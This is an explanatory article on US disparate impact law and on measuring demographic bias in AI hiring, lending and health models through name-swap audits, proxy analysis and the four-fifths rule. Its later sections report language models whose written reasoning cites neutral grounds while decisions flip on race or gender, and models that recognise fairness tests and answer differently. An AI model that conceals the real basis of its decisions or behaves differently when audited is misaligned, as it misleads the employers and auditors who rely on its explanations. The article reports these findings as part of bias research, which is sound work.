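# The retreat from disparate impact law in the United States and the measurement of fairness in AI models

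## What is disparate impact law?

Disparate impact is a form of discrimination under United States law in which a practice that is neutral on its face, such as a hiring test or a minimum credit score, disproportionately harms a protected group without a good enough reason. A protected group shares a trait that discrimination law covers, such as race, sex, age or disability. A person who brings a disparate impact claim does not have to show that anyone meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court first recognized the doctrine in a 1971 employment case, and the doctrine later spread to housing, lending and programs that receive federal money. Since April 2025 the federal government has been withdrawing from it, although the main statutes remain in force. Employers, lenders and landlords increasingly use AI models to score applicants, and much of the practice of testing those models for fairness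 grew out of disparate impact law.

Disparate treatment, the more familiar form of discrimination, means treating a person worse because of a protected trait. The UNC School of Government, in *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration, Part 2* (2025), gives the example of an employer who announces a dislike of women in the workplace and hires a man instead. Disparate treatment is intentional, but it does not require hostility. An employer who sets separate pass marks for men and women treats people differently because of sex, even if the motive is kind. The Congressional Research Service notes in *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) that many federal antidiscrimination laws cover both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

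Disparate treatment is an intent standard, under which liability depends on the purpose or reason behind a decision. Disparate impact is an outcome standard. When a practice affects groups unequally, a court considers whether it has an adequate justification.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Duke Power Company openly discriminated at its Dan River power station in North Carolina until Title VII took effect on July 2, 1965. The company employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four operating departments.

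In 1955 the company began requiring a high school diploma for a first assignment to any department except Labor. When it dropped the racial restriction in 1965, it began requiring a diploma for transfers out of Labor too. On the day Title VII took effect, it began requiring new employees who wanted to work outside Labor to also earn satisfactory scores on two commercial aptitude tests. A few months later it let existing employees without a diploma qualify for transfer by passing two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have screened out about half of those graduates.

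The Court cited figures from outside the plant to show the effect of these rules. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had completed high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers passed a set of tests that included the same two.

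A federal appeals court ruled for Duke Power because it found that neither requirement had a discriminatory purpose and that the company had applied both fairly to white and Black workers. The Supreme Court did not overturn the finding about purpose, but it reversed the result without dissent. Chief Justice Warren Burger acknowledged that the company had paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who returned to finish high school. But the absence of discriminatory intent, he wrote, "does not redeem" procedures that operate as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure ability to do the job. He wrote that Congress had directed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation."

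The Court rejected the two requirements because Duke Power had not shown that they were related to the job. The company had adopted them without meaningful study, and a vice president testified only that it had judged they would generally improve the workforce. Yet white employees hired before the diploma rule, many of whom could not have met it, had continued to perform well and win promotions. Duke Power also pointed out that Title VII expressly allows professionally developed ability tests, but the Court followed the EEOC's guidelines and read that provision as covering only job-related tests.

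The ruling did not require employers to hire in proportion to population or to give up testing. Burger wrote that tests must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract," and that Congress had not told employers to prefer less qualified people because of their minority origins.

The Court's reading of the statute is still disputed. One clause of *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* makes it unlawful to refuse to hire a person "because of" race. The next makes it unlawful to classify employees or applicants in ways that "would deprive or tend to deprive" them of opportunities. Defenders of *Griggs* rely on the second clause, since its wording concerns effects. Critics reply that it also contains the words "because of."

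*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, reads *Griggs v. Duke Power* more narrowly. It argues that the finding of innocent purpose was doubtful, given the segregated plant and the date the tests were introduced, and that courts should treat disparate impact as a tool for detecting likely intentional discrimination. The suspicion about Duke Power is reasonable, but anyone who reads the decision this way must explain Burger's express statement that good intent is no defense.

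### Three steps, and who has to prove what

For nearly two decades after *Griggs*, judges worked out the details case by case. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a narrow majority of the U.S. Supreme Court made claims harder to win. At the Alaskan salmon canneries in the case, Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled jobs on the cannery line, and white workers held most of the better-paid jobs elsewhere. The workers' statistics compared the racial make-up of the two sets of jobs. The majority held that the racial make-up of the better-paid jobs should instead be compared with that of the qualified applicants for them, because most cannery workers had never sought those jobs. It also required the workers to trace any gap to a particular hiring practice.

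The majority then eased the employer's task by requiring it only to produce some evidence of a business justification (a burden of production). The workers would carry the burden of persuasion throughout, so they would have to convince the court and would lose if the evidence was evenly balanced.

Two years later, in the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*, Congress declared that *Wards Cove* had weakened federal civil rights protections and set out to codify "business necessity" and "job related" as the Court had used those terms in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. It also wrote the three steps of a disparate impact case into Title VII and defined "demonstrates" to mean meeting the burdens of production and persuasion. Congress kept the requirement that plaintiffs identify a particular practice, with one exception discussed below.

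An invented case shows how the steps work. A parcel company hiring dispatchers rejects anyone who fails a timed written reasoning test. Of 400 white applicants, 240 (60%) pass, compared with 72 of 200 Black applicants (36%). Some of the rejected Black applicants sue.

**First, the applicants must show that a particular practice causes a disparity.** Dividing the 36% pass rate by the 60% pass rate gives 0.60, well below the 0.80 that federal agencies have used as a rule of thumb. Showing that few of the company's dispatchers are Black would not be enough, because many things besides the test could explain that. If a later interview favored Black applicants enough to balance the final group of hires, the company still could not use that balance as a defense, because the test had shut people out before the interview.

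If the company blends the test score with other information so thoroughly that nobody can separate the parts for analysis, the applicants may challenge the whole process as one practice. Congress wrote this exception into the 1991 act. If the company demonstrates at this step that the test does not cause the gap, it does not have to justify using the test.

**In step two, the company must show that the test is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity."** Business necessity is the defense that a practice with a disparate impact serves a legitimate need. For example, the company might have followed its current dispatchers for a year and found that those with higher scores misroute fewer parcels, which is the kind of evidence Duke Power lacked. If the company can offer only a manager's belief that the test improves the staff, its defense is about as weak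 as Duke Power's, and the applicants win without reaching the third step.

Title VII does not define how strong the employer's need must be, and the question has long been disputed. In *Griggs* the Court demanded a "manifest relationship" between the requirement and the job. In *Wards Cove* the majority asked only that a practice serve legitimate goals "in a significant way," while conceding that the Court had phrased the test differently in different cases. The Office of Legal Counsel now takes a position much more favorable to employers, that a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and that courts should presume that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are job related. The Court struck down both kinds of requirement in *Griggs*, so this reading is hard to reconcile with a statute that Congress passed to codify that decision.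 The opinion guides federal agencies, but courts can reject it.

**In step three, the applicants show that a less discriminatory alternative exists and that the company refuses to adopt it.** A less discriminatory alternative is another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparate impact. The applicants might point to a simulated dispatching exercise that predicts misrouted parcels as well as the written test does, with pass rates of 58% for white applicants and 52% for Black applicants. If they prove this and the company still keeps using the written test, they win, even though the company proved at step two that its test works.

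The law is less clear when the alternative is slightly worse or somewhat more expensive. The majority in *Wards Cove* required alternatives to be equally effective, with cost as a factor. Congress then tied this step to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before that decision. But four justices had already written in a 1988 case that cost was relevant, so returning to the earlier law did not settle the question.

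The company may not keep the written test and lower the pass mark for Black applicants, because the 1991 act also prohibits employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case against the city of New Haven, also limits when an employer may throw out a test after seeing the results by race. The law therefore directs employers toward a better test for everyone.

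### A different footing in each field

The three steps look similar outside employment, but their legal authority varies a good deal, which affects how easily a government can remove them.

| Field | Statute | Basis of the outcome standard | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII | Statutory text since 1991 | Congress, or the Supreme Court on constitutional grounds |
| Housing | Fair Housing Act | The Supreme Court's reading of the statute in 2015 | Congress or the Supreme Court |
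| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Regulation, and a disputed reading of the statute | The agency, for the regulation; Congress or the courts, for the statute |
| Programs that receive federal funds | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Regulation only | The agencies that wrote the regulations |

In housing, the decisive case was *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Texas nonprofit that helps low-income families find homes sued the state agency that distributes federal tax credits for affordable housing. It alleged that the agency perpetuated segregation by granting too many credits in Black city neighborhoods and too few in white suburbs. The Congressional Research Service's *Disparate Impact Claims Under the Fair Housing Act* (2015) explains why a five-justice majority allowed disparate impact claims under the Act. The Act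 makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race and other traits. The majority read that phrase as referring to the consequences of an action, much as the Court had read the employment statute in *Griggs* and the federal age discrimination law in a later case. It also noted that when Congress amended the housing act in 1988, appeals courts were already allowing disparate impact claims, and that the amendments included exemptions that presupposed such claims. The four dissenters argued that Congress had not authorized these claims in 1968 and that nothing since had changed the law's meaning.

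The majority said that a statistical gap alone is not enough, and that plaintiffs must meet a "robust causality requirement" by showing that the defendant's own policy produced the gap. The defendant can then show that the policy is necessary to achieve a valid interest, and the plaintiff can respond with a less discriminatory alternative. The majority also said that judges should dismiss weak claims early.

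The Congressional Research Service reports one scholar's count of 92 housing cases in which a federal appeals court ruled on a disparate impact claim between 1971 and June 2013. The courts ruled for plaintiffs in 18 of them, about a fifth. They also overturned 12 of the 18 lower-court rulings that had favored plaintiffs. The count covers only appeals, so it is weak evidence about settlements or about policies that landlords and cities changed to avoid a suit. Still, it suggests that a statistical disparity alone is not enough to win.

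Disparate impact claims have a weaker legal basis in credit. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* (2025), lists equal credit laws among those that have supported disparate impact theories. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits lenders from discriminating against applicants, has no phrase like "otherwise make unavailable." Supporters of these claims have relied on the act's history and on Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act itself covers disparate impact.

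Disparate impact rules have the weakest legal basis when applied to schools, hospitals, police departments and other bodies that receive federal funds. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits these bodies from discriminating by race, color or national origin, but the Supreme Court has held that the statute itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. For decades, federal agencies also had regulations under Title VI that prohibited disparate impact. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a challenge to Alabama's policy of giving its driver's license examination only in English, the Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce those regulations. That left enforcement to the agencies, and in December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded the disparate impact portions of its own Title VI rules.

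The Constitution, which underlies all of these statutes, contains no outcome standard. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington, D.C., police force challenged a written test that they failed more often than white applicants did. The facts resembled those of *Griggs*, but here the Supreme Court applied the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It held that a neutral law or policy does not violate that guarantee merely because it burdens one race more than another. A challenger must show that the policy had a discriminatory purpose.

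Disparate impact law therefore exists only where Congress or an agency has created it, and no constitutional rule would prevent its repeal. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and argues that equal protection forbids liability based on effects alone, because the threat of it pushes employers to make decisions by race.

### Models that score people

An employer applies a hiring model to all applicants alike, as Duke Power did with its tests, and the model can exclude a protected group without anyone intending it. Intent may be even harder to prove with a model, because the companies that build and use it are often different, and neither may know why a given applicant scored low. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights argues in *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) that disparate impact law lets people challenge such systems when their unfairness is hidden. The Leadership Conference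 is an advocacy coalition with a stake in the doctrine, but the structure of the law supports its point. At step one the plaintiff needs the model's selection rates for each group, at step two the employer needs evidence that scores predict job performance, and at step three the plaintiff needs another model that performs as well with a smaller gap. People can measure all of these without seeing inside the model or proving intent, but they need data that the employer usually holds. When the majority in *Wards Cove* required workers to trace disparities to particular practices, it said they could obtain the employer's records through litigation. It added that the Uniform Guidelines, the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection, obliged many employers to keep records of how their tests affected each group.

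## How does a trained model come to disadvantage a group?

A company that builds a scoring model usually collects past cases and has software learn the scoring rules from them. Each case has some inputs, such as an applicant's education and postcode, and a label, the result the model should learn to predict, such as whether the applicant got the job. During training, the software compares the model's predictions with the labels and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce the errors. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Its developer then usually trains it further on people's ratings of its answers. Any of these steps can introduce a disparity between groups without anyone intending it.

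Researchers use the word "bias" for two different findings. The first is that a model's output changes when only a signal of group changes, as when the same résumé gets a lower score under another name. Researchers look for this with a name-swap test, which compares the model's outputs for two copies of a file that differ only in the name or another such signal. The second is that outputs differ between groups because other inputs differ. Duke Power's diploma rule worked this way, because fewer Black applicants had finished high school. A model can produce either finding without the other, and a name-swap test detects only the first.

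### Labels, targets and small groups

Suppose the parcel company from the earlier example replaces its written test with a model trained on its managers' past hiring decisions. If the managers rejected Black applicants they would have hired had they been white, the training data labels those applicants unsuitable, and the model reduces its errors by giving similar applicants low scores. The model will appear highly accurate when checked against the same records, because they contain the same prejudice. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) recounts a frequently cited real case, in which Amazon scrapped a résumé-screening tool because it discriminated against women.

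Labels can also depend on who was investigated. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) collects 15 civil enforcement actions over algorithms in the United States. In one, homeowners allege that State Farm's claims software predicted more fraud from Black policyholders and so subjected them to more scrutiny. An insurer that investigates one group more often will find more fraud in it, even if both groups commit fraud at the same rate. If the insurer trains its next model on those findings, the model will predict more fraud from that group again.

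A model can also disadvantage a group when its label is accurate but is a poor proxy for what the user wants to predict. A hospital may want to find the patients who most need extra care. Spending is easier to record than need, so the developer trains the model to predict spending. If doctors have spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the model will correctly predict lower costs for the Black patients, and the hospital will wrongly treat them as healthier. A widely used commercial risk algorithm had this flaw and reproduced racial bias at the scale of millions of patients, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) notes in its review of the field.

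Training reduces a model's total error across all cases, which puts small groups at a disadvantage. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of the majority and 30% of a group that makes up 5% of the cases, for an overall error rate of 11%. Bringing the group's error rate down to 10% would lower the overall rate by only one percentage point, so training gives that improvement little weight. The model also has few examples of the group to learn from, so its predictions for members tend to cluster near the average. This makes the group's strong applicants harder to identify, which hurts them most when the cutoff is high.

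The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's facial recognition system wrongly matched customers to suspected shoplifters, and that false matches were especially likely for Black, Latino, Asian and female customers. Too few training images of these groups could cause such a pattern, but so could poor cameras or a loose threshold for declaring a match. Rite Aid settled, as did many of the other defendants that Chien and colleagues list, so these cases are better evidence of harm than of its cause. Some automated disparities do not come from learning. The EEOC alleged that recruiting software at the tutoring company iTutor rejected women over 55 and men over 60, which looks like a rule that somebody wrote.

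### What a language model absorbs from text

A language model can acquire associations about groups without any labels about applicants. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues found such associations in 12 models, the newest of them GPT-4, in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They showed each model short texts in African American English or standardized American English, never mentioned race, and asked about the writer. The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the text was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standardized English. When the defendant was described as guilty of murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standardized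 English.

In one part of the experiment, the two sets of texts were translations of each other, which made it similar to a name-swap test. In the other part, the texts also differed in topic. The percentages pool both parts, so they do not perfectly isolate the effect of dialect, although Hofmann and colleagues report consistent results in both.

The researchers think the problem starts with the training text. The web contains stereotypes about speakers of African American English, including mocking imitations of it. Developers filter out much of the open racism, and human raters penalize what remains, but few people notice prejudice that never names a race. A comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, fits this account. The feedback made the model's statements about African Americans much more favorable but had no clear effect on its associations with the dialect.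 Models have changed a great deal since then, so the percentages are out of date. It still matters for test design that developers may train away a model's reaction to explicit signals and leave its reaction to subtle ones.

### Why deleting the trait does not remove the disparity

An employer worried about racial bias may delete race from the data, but other inputs, such as postcode, can still carry the same information. Such an input is called a proxy, and a model can use it to learn how the labels differ between racial groups.

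Suppose the parcel company's managers used to hire 50% of white applicants and 30% of equally qualified Black applicants. The company removes race from the data and trains a model on one remaining input, the applicant's side of the city. Equal numbers of each group apply, with 80% of white applicants living in the north and 80% of Black applicants living in the south. The past hiring rate is 46% among northern applicants (80% of 50 plus 20% of 30) and 34% among southern applicants. The model learns these rates as its scores. White applicants average 43.6 and Black applicants 36.4, so 7.2 of the original 20 points of difference remain after race is removed. Adding more proxies for race, such as the applicant's college or club, would restore more of the gap. If the proxies together identified race perfectly, the gap would again be 20 points.

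The final decisions can be more unequal than the old ones. If the company interviews everyone who scores above 40, it interviews all the northern applicants and none of the southern ones, which means 80% of the white applicants and 20% of the Black applicants. A name-swap test would not detect this disparity, because the model doesn't use names and gives neighbors the same score.

Deletion also leaves untouched any disparity that runs through real qualifications. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, try to separate the two. They built 60,800 artificial résumés for five occupations from US population surveys, so that education and experience differ between groups roughly as they do among real workers. They then split the effect of group membership on a model's score into parts:

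total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

The qualifications are education and years of experience, and the proxies are name and address. The researchers estimate the effect through proxies by asking how the average score would change if names and addresses followed the other group's pattern while education and experience stayed the same. The direct effect is whatever does not pass through any of these four, such as the effect of a photograph. A plain comparison of average scores can miss discrimination because a penalty from names can cancel an advantage from education. In tests of eight models, Yu and colleagues identified five patterns of discrimination that such a comparison missed.

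Yu and colleagues call the part of a gap that runs through qualifications the "business necessity path" and describe it as legally permissible. However, the employer has to prove business necessity, and Duke Power failed to do so for its diploma rule. The method can show how much of a gap runs through education, but the employer needs separate evidence that education predicts performance in the job.

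Deleting signs of group membership is harder with language models, because they read prose, which an employer cannot strip field by field. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, then produced 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of a group. The models identified the intended ethnicity almost perfectly. They could infer ethnicity from languages alone, and gender from activities and hobbies. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) kept the language line the same across 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney. Nine models still identified the intended background from community work and interests in about 76% of cases. When the hints were faint, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% across models.

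The two teams disagree about whether this knowledge changes decisions. Tan and colleagues found that 18 models tended to rank résumés with the markers of Chinese and Caucasian men highest and those with Indian and Malay markers lowest. On average, the share of jobs for which a résumé tied for the top score was 6 to 7 percentage points higher for the best-placed group than for the worst-placed group. Chen and Xiao found differences of less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale and no detectable effect on shortlisting.

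Declared languages may explain part of the conflict. When Tan and colleagues varied only the language line, the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models. None of the job advertisements required a language, but an employer in Singapore could value Mandarin, so the language line may have been both a proxy for ethnicity and something close to a skill. The two studies also use different measures. In Tan and colleagues' test, a résumé can lose a tie for first place by a single point, whereas most models in the Sydney experiment shortlisted every candidate, so their shortlists could not show a gap.

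### Name-swap tests from 2023 to 2026

Economists used name swaps to test human employers long before researchers used them to test models. In a 2004 American experiment, résumés with distinctively white names drew 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical résumés with distinctively Black names. Early tests of language models often found a preference for white names too.

Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn documents into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar they are. They put 120 names on more than 500 real résumés and checked which versions were most similar to 571 job descriptions. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of their tests and female names in 11.1%, and résumés with Black men's names fared worst. Those percentages measure how often a difference appeared, not how large it was. Changing how the names were matched for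 how common they are could reverse whether white or Black names came out ahead in most tests.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a much larger test on 14 chat models released between 2023 and 2026. For about 6,000 real job postings, they wrote pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name, and the model had to decide whether to give each candidate a phone screen. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. That is a difference of 510 out of 24,024 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. No later model significantly favored white or male names. The table shows five of the 14 models, with positive numbers where white or male names did better.

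| Model | White minus Black callback rate (points) | Male minus female callback rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Both gaps for GPT-5.4-mini are statistically indistinguishable from zero, as is the gender gap for Gemini. Seven of the 13 later models favored Black names by a margin that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The largest gap was 3.01 points, in a small Llama model. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the pattern in web text and then moved closer to neutral. The sequence of OpenAI models is consistent with this explanation, but that evidence depends on a single model from 2023, and the researchers did not observe how any of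 the models were trained.

### Realistic prompts

The prompt can matter as much as the model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a warning against discrimination to simple hiring prompts from earlier studies and found gaps in interview rates close to zero. They then added details a real employer might include: a company's name and location, text about its culture from its careers page, and sometimes an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same warnings, the gaps rose to as much as 12 percentage points. When gaps appeared, they favored Black over white candidates and female over male candidates in every model tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

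The researchers suspected that language on Meta's careers page was causing the gap. They removed every phrase praising diversity, but the gap stayed about the same size, so the cause remains unclear.

The same experiment shows how a college can act as a proxy for race in a language model. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added membership in an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white university nearby (Georgetown or Emory). The open models they tested favored the candidates from the Black colleges. Because a college can also signal prestige or academic focus, this alone would not prove that the models had inferred race. The researchers therefore used an unrelated set of texts to find the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes Black from white people, and neutralized it while the models processed the résumés.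 The gap shrank sharply, which is good evidence that the models were responding to race.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found effects in the same direction with a more automated method. One language model proposed traits that might affect a decision, another rewrote each file to add or remove the trait, and a statistical test compared seven target models' decisions with and without it. In hiring, the effects that passed every filter were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points and favored female candidates and candidates with Black-sounding names. The hiring files came from Karvonen and Marks, so the two results are not fully independent.

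A preference for Black or female candidates is still a difference in treatment by race or sex, and Title VII protects white and male applicants too. Such a preference is also a poor guide to who is hired overall. A model that adds three points for Black names can select far fewer Black applicants if it relies heavily on a credential that fewer of them hold.

### Audits that find no gap, or the opposite one

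The newest models in this group of studies show the smallest differences between demographic groups. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The requests covered hiring, lending and emergency triage, and the applications differed only in the applicant's name. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, callback rates differed by 0.2 percentage points. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic effect the researchers measured.

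Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the data to check whether their null result could be due to a weak test. The analysis detected the larger disparities reliably but the smallest ones poorly. The hiring data are precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported earlier in a study of charitable aid, but the lending and triage data are not. The prompts were also minimal, so the study does not show how these models would behave if the prompt included a company's careers page and a strict quota, the conditions under which Karvonen and Marks found gaps.

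Models may also behave differently when they can recognize a test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what some of the requests were for. When four identical applications differed only in race, the models described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time without prompting, and they always ranked the candidates as tied. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference. Because this most obvious form of the test yielded no information, the researchers had to vary the quality of the applications to get usable rankings.

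The opposite design, which forbids ties, can create a gap unrelated to race. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés, minority candidates appeared to succeed at 0.39 times the rate of the comparison group, which would look like severe disparate impact. The models were mostly picking whichever résumé came first or had more text, and the gap disappeared when the researchers allowed ties.

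Health audits have produced similarly mixed results. Human clinicians in the United States undertreat pain in Black and Hispanic patients compared with white patients, so a model trained on their writing might do the same. Young and Matthews gave pain cases to 17 models in 24 configurations, varied the patient's race and sex by an explicit label or by name, and compared each answer with the answer for a white man. None of the 1,386 differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and ratings of pain severity were equivalent within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because a smaller first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The few differences that held up within a single model favored Black patients. The choice of model mattered far more, with the same reference patient receiving the high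 opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses depending on the model.

Other health audits do report that changing a patient's gender changes the answer. Young and Matthews cite their own earlier work on emergency triage, in which between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers changed, depending on the model. Some of this apparent effect is likely to be noise, because in another study they cite, six models gave different answers to the same prompt in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeat runs. Young and Matthews also describe a triage audit in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use changed a patient's priority in harmful ways, while race did not. If one racial group has more homeless patients, that model would disadvantage the group even though it passes a name-swap test.

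The older pattern of favoring men persists in salary estimates. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five mostly older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, by having them estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male version, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

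The male versions also carried words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic," so the test did not isolate the effect of the name. In a follow-up on 300 résumés with matching wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the expert. The masculine wording raised it in every case. Men and women may word their real résumés differently, so an employer could see a gap even if names had no effect on the model. Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no on an interview, and a model may well favor one gender on that question and the other on pay.

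An audit that measures only average gaps can also miss unstable treatment. For *Bias in the Tails* (2026), Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries under different names. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied slightly with the name, mostly at the extremes. In a simulated hiring process, this variation pushed decisions in both directions, so its effects could cancel out in an average. When the baseline is a nameless résumé, part of an apparent racial penalty may come from having a name at all. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), which compares named résumés with nameless ones, one model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with none.

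### What models give as their reasons

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but reading it may not reveal discrimination to an employer. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations of models that showed significant gaps and found no mention of race or gender. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher. For 63 résumés, changing only the signal of race or gender flipped the decision. In every case, the written reasoning gave neutral-sounding grounds and did not acknowledge the signal.

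Arcuschin and colleagues found that models often, but far from always, fail to mention a trait that affects their decisions. They counted an effect as unstated if the model cited the trait in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped. Even saying that the trait did not matter counted as citing it. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged loan applications, adding a sentence saying the applicant belonged to a minority religion raised approvals by 3.7 percentage points, and the model cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the same debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in one and an acceptable risk in the other. Other models did cite the trait. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the researchers set aside four of the six versions of the gender test in hiring because the model's reasoning cited gender too often for the effect to count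 as unstated.

Asking a model for reasons does not reliably change its decisions. In the tests by Karvonen and Marks, step-by-step reasoning removed the racial gap that Meta's careers page had produced, but a gap returned when they added the instruction to accept only the top 10%. When Tan and colleagues asked for two or three sentences of explanation before each verdict, the average gap between groups rose slightly, though some models improved.

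## How is disparate impact measured in a model?

A plaintiff can take the first step of a disparate impact case using only a model's decisions and each applicant's group. Suppose an employer uses a model to choose whom to interview, and the model selects 180 of the 600 applicants in group A and 84 of the 400 in group B.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) sets out a four-step calculation for applying the Uniform Guidelines. An investigator first divides the number of people selected from each group by the number who applied. For example, a model might select 30% of applicants from group A and 21% from group B. The investigator then finds the group with the highest selection rate, here A, and divides B's rate by A's to get the adverse impact ratio, 21/30 or 0.70. Finally, the investigator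 applies the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible disparate impact, so this model fails.

The same steps work for more than two groups. In the agencies' example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios to the white rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the rate for American Indians falls below the four-fifths threshold. The agencies did not require employers to compare combinations of race and sex, so the test can miss disparities between those groups. Suppose a model selects 40% of white men and Black women but only 20% of white women and Black men. If the four groups are equally large, the selection rate is 30% for each race and each sex, and both ratios are 1.0.

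The agencies described the rule as a practical way to focus on serious discrepancies and expressly said it was not a legal definition. Courts have mostly agreed. Raghavan and Kim (2026) write in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that a ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Some companies that sell scoring models nevertheless cite the rule as a measure of legal compliance.

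One weakness of the ratio is that it depends heavily on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The selective employer fails the rule with a ratio of 0.75, although its two hiring rates differ by half a percentage point, while the other passes with a ratio of 0.81 and a difference of 17 points.

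The result can also change when an investigator compares rejection rates instead of selection rates. The agencies gave the example of an employer that rejects anyone with an arrest record, which excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, which is well above the 0.8 threshold. Yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. The agencies said they would still treat this policy as having an adverse impact, because the gap was both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice.

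### Could the gap be chance?

Even a lottery would rarely select exactly the same share of two groups. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. For the employer's model, the calculation starts from the overall selection rate, 264 out of 1,000 or 0.264:

standard error = √(0.264 × 0.736 × (1/600 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.0285

z = (0.30 − 0.21) / 0.0285 ≈ 3.2

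The standard error is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce, and z is the actual gap divided by the standard error. A lottery would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 16 times in 10,000, so chance is a poor explanation for the model's results.

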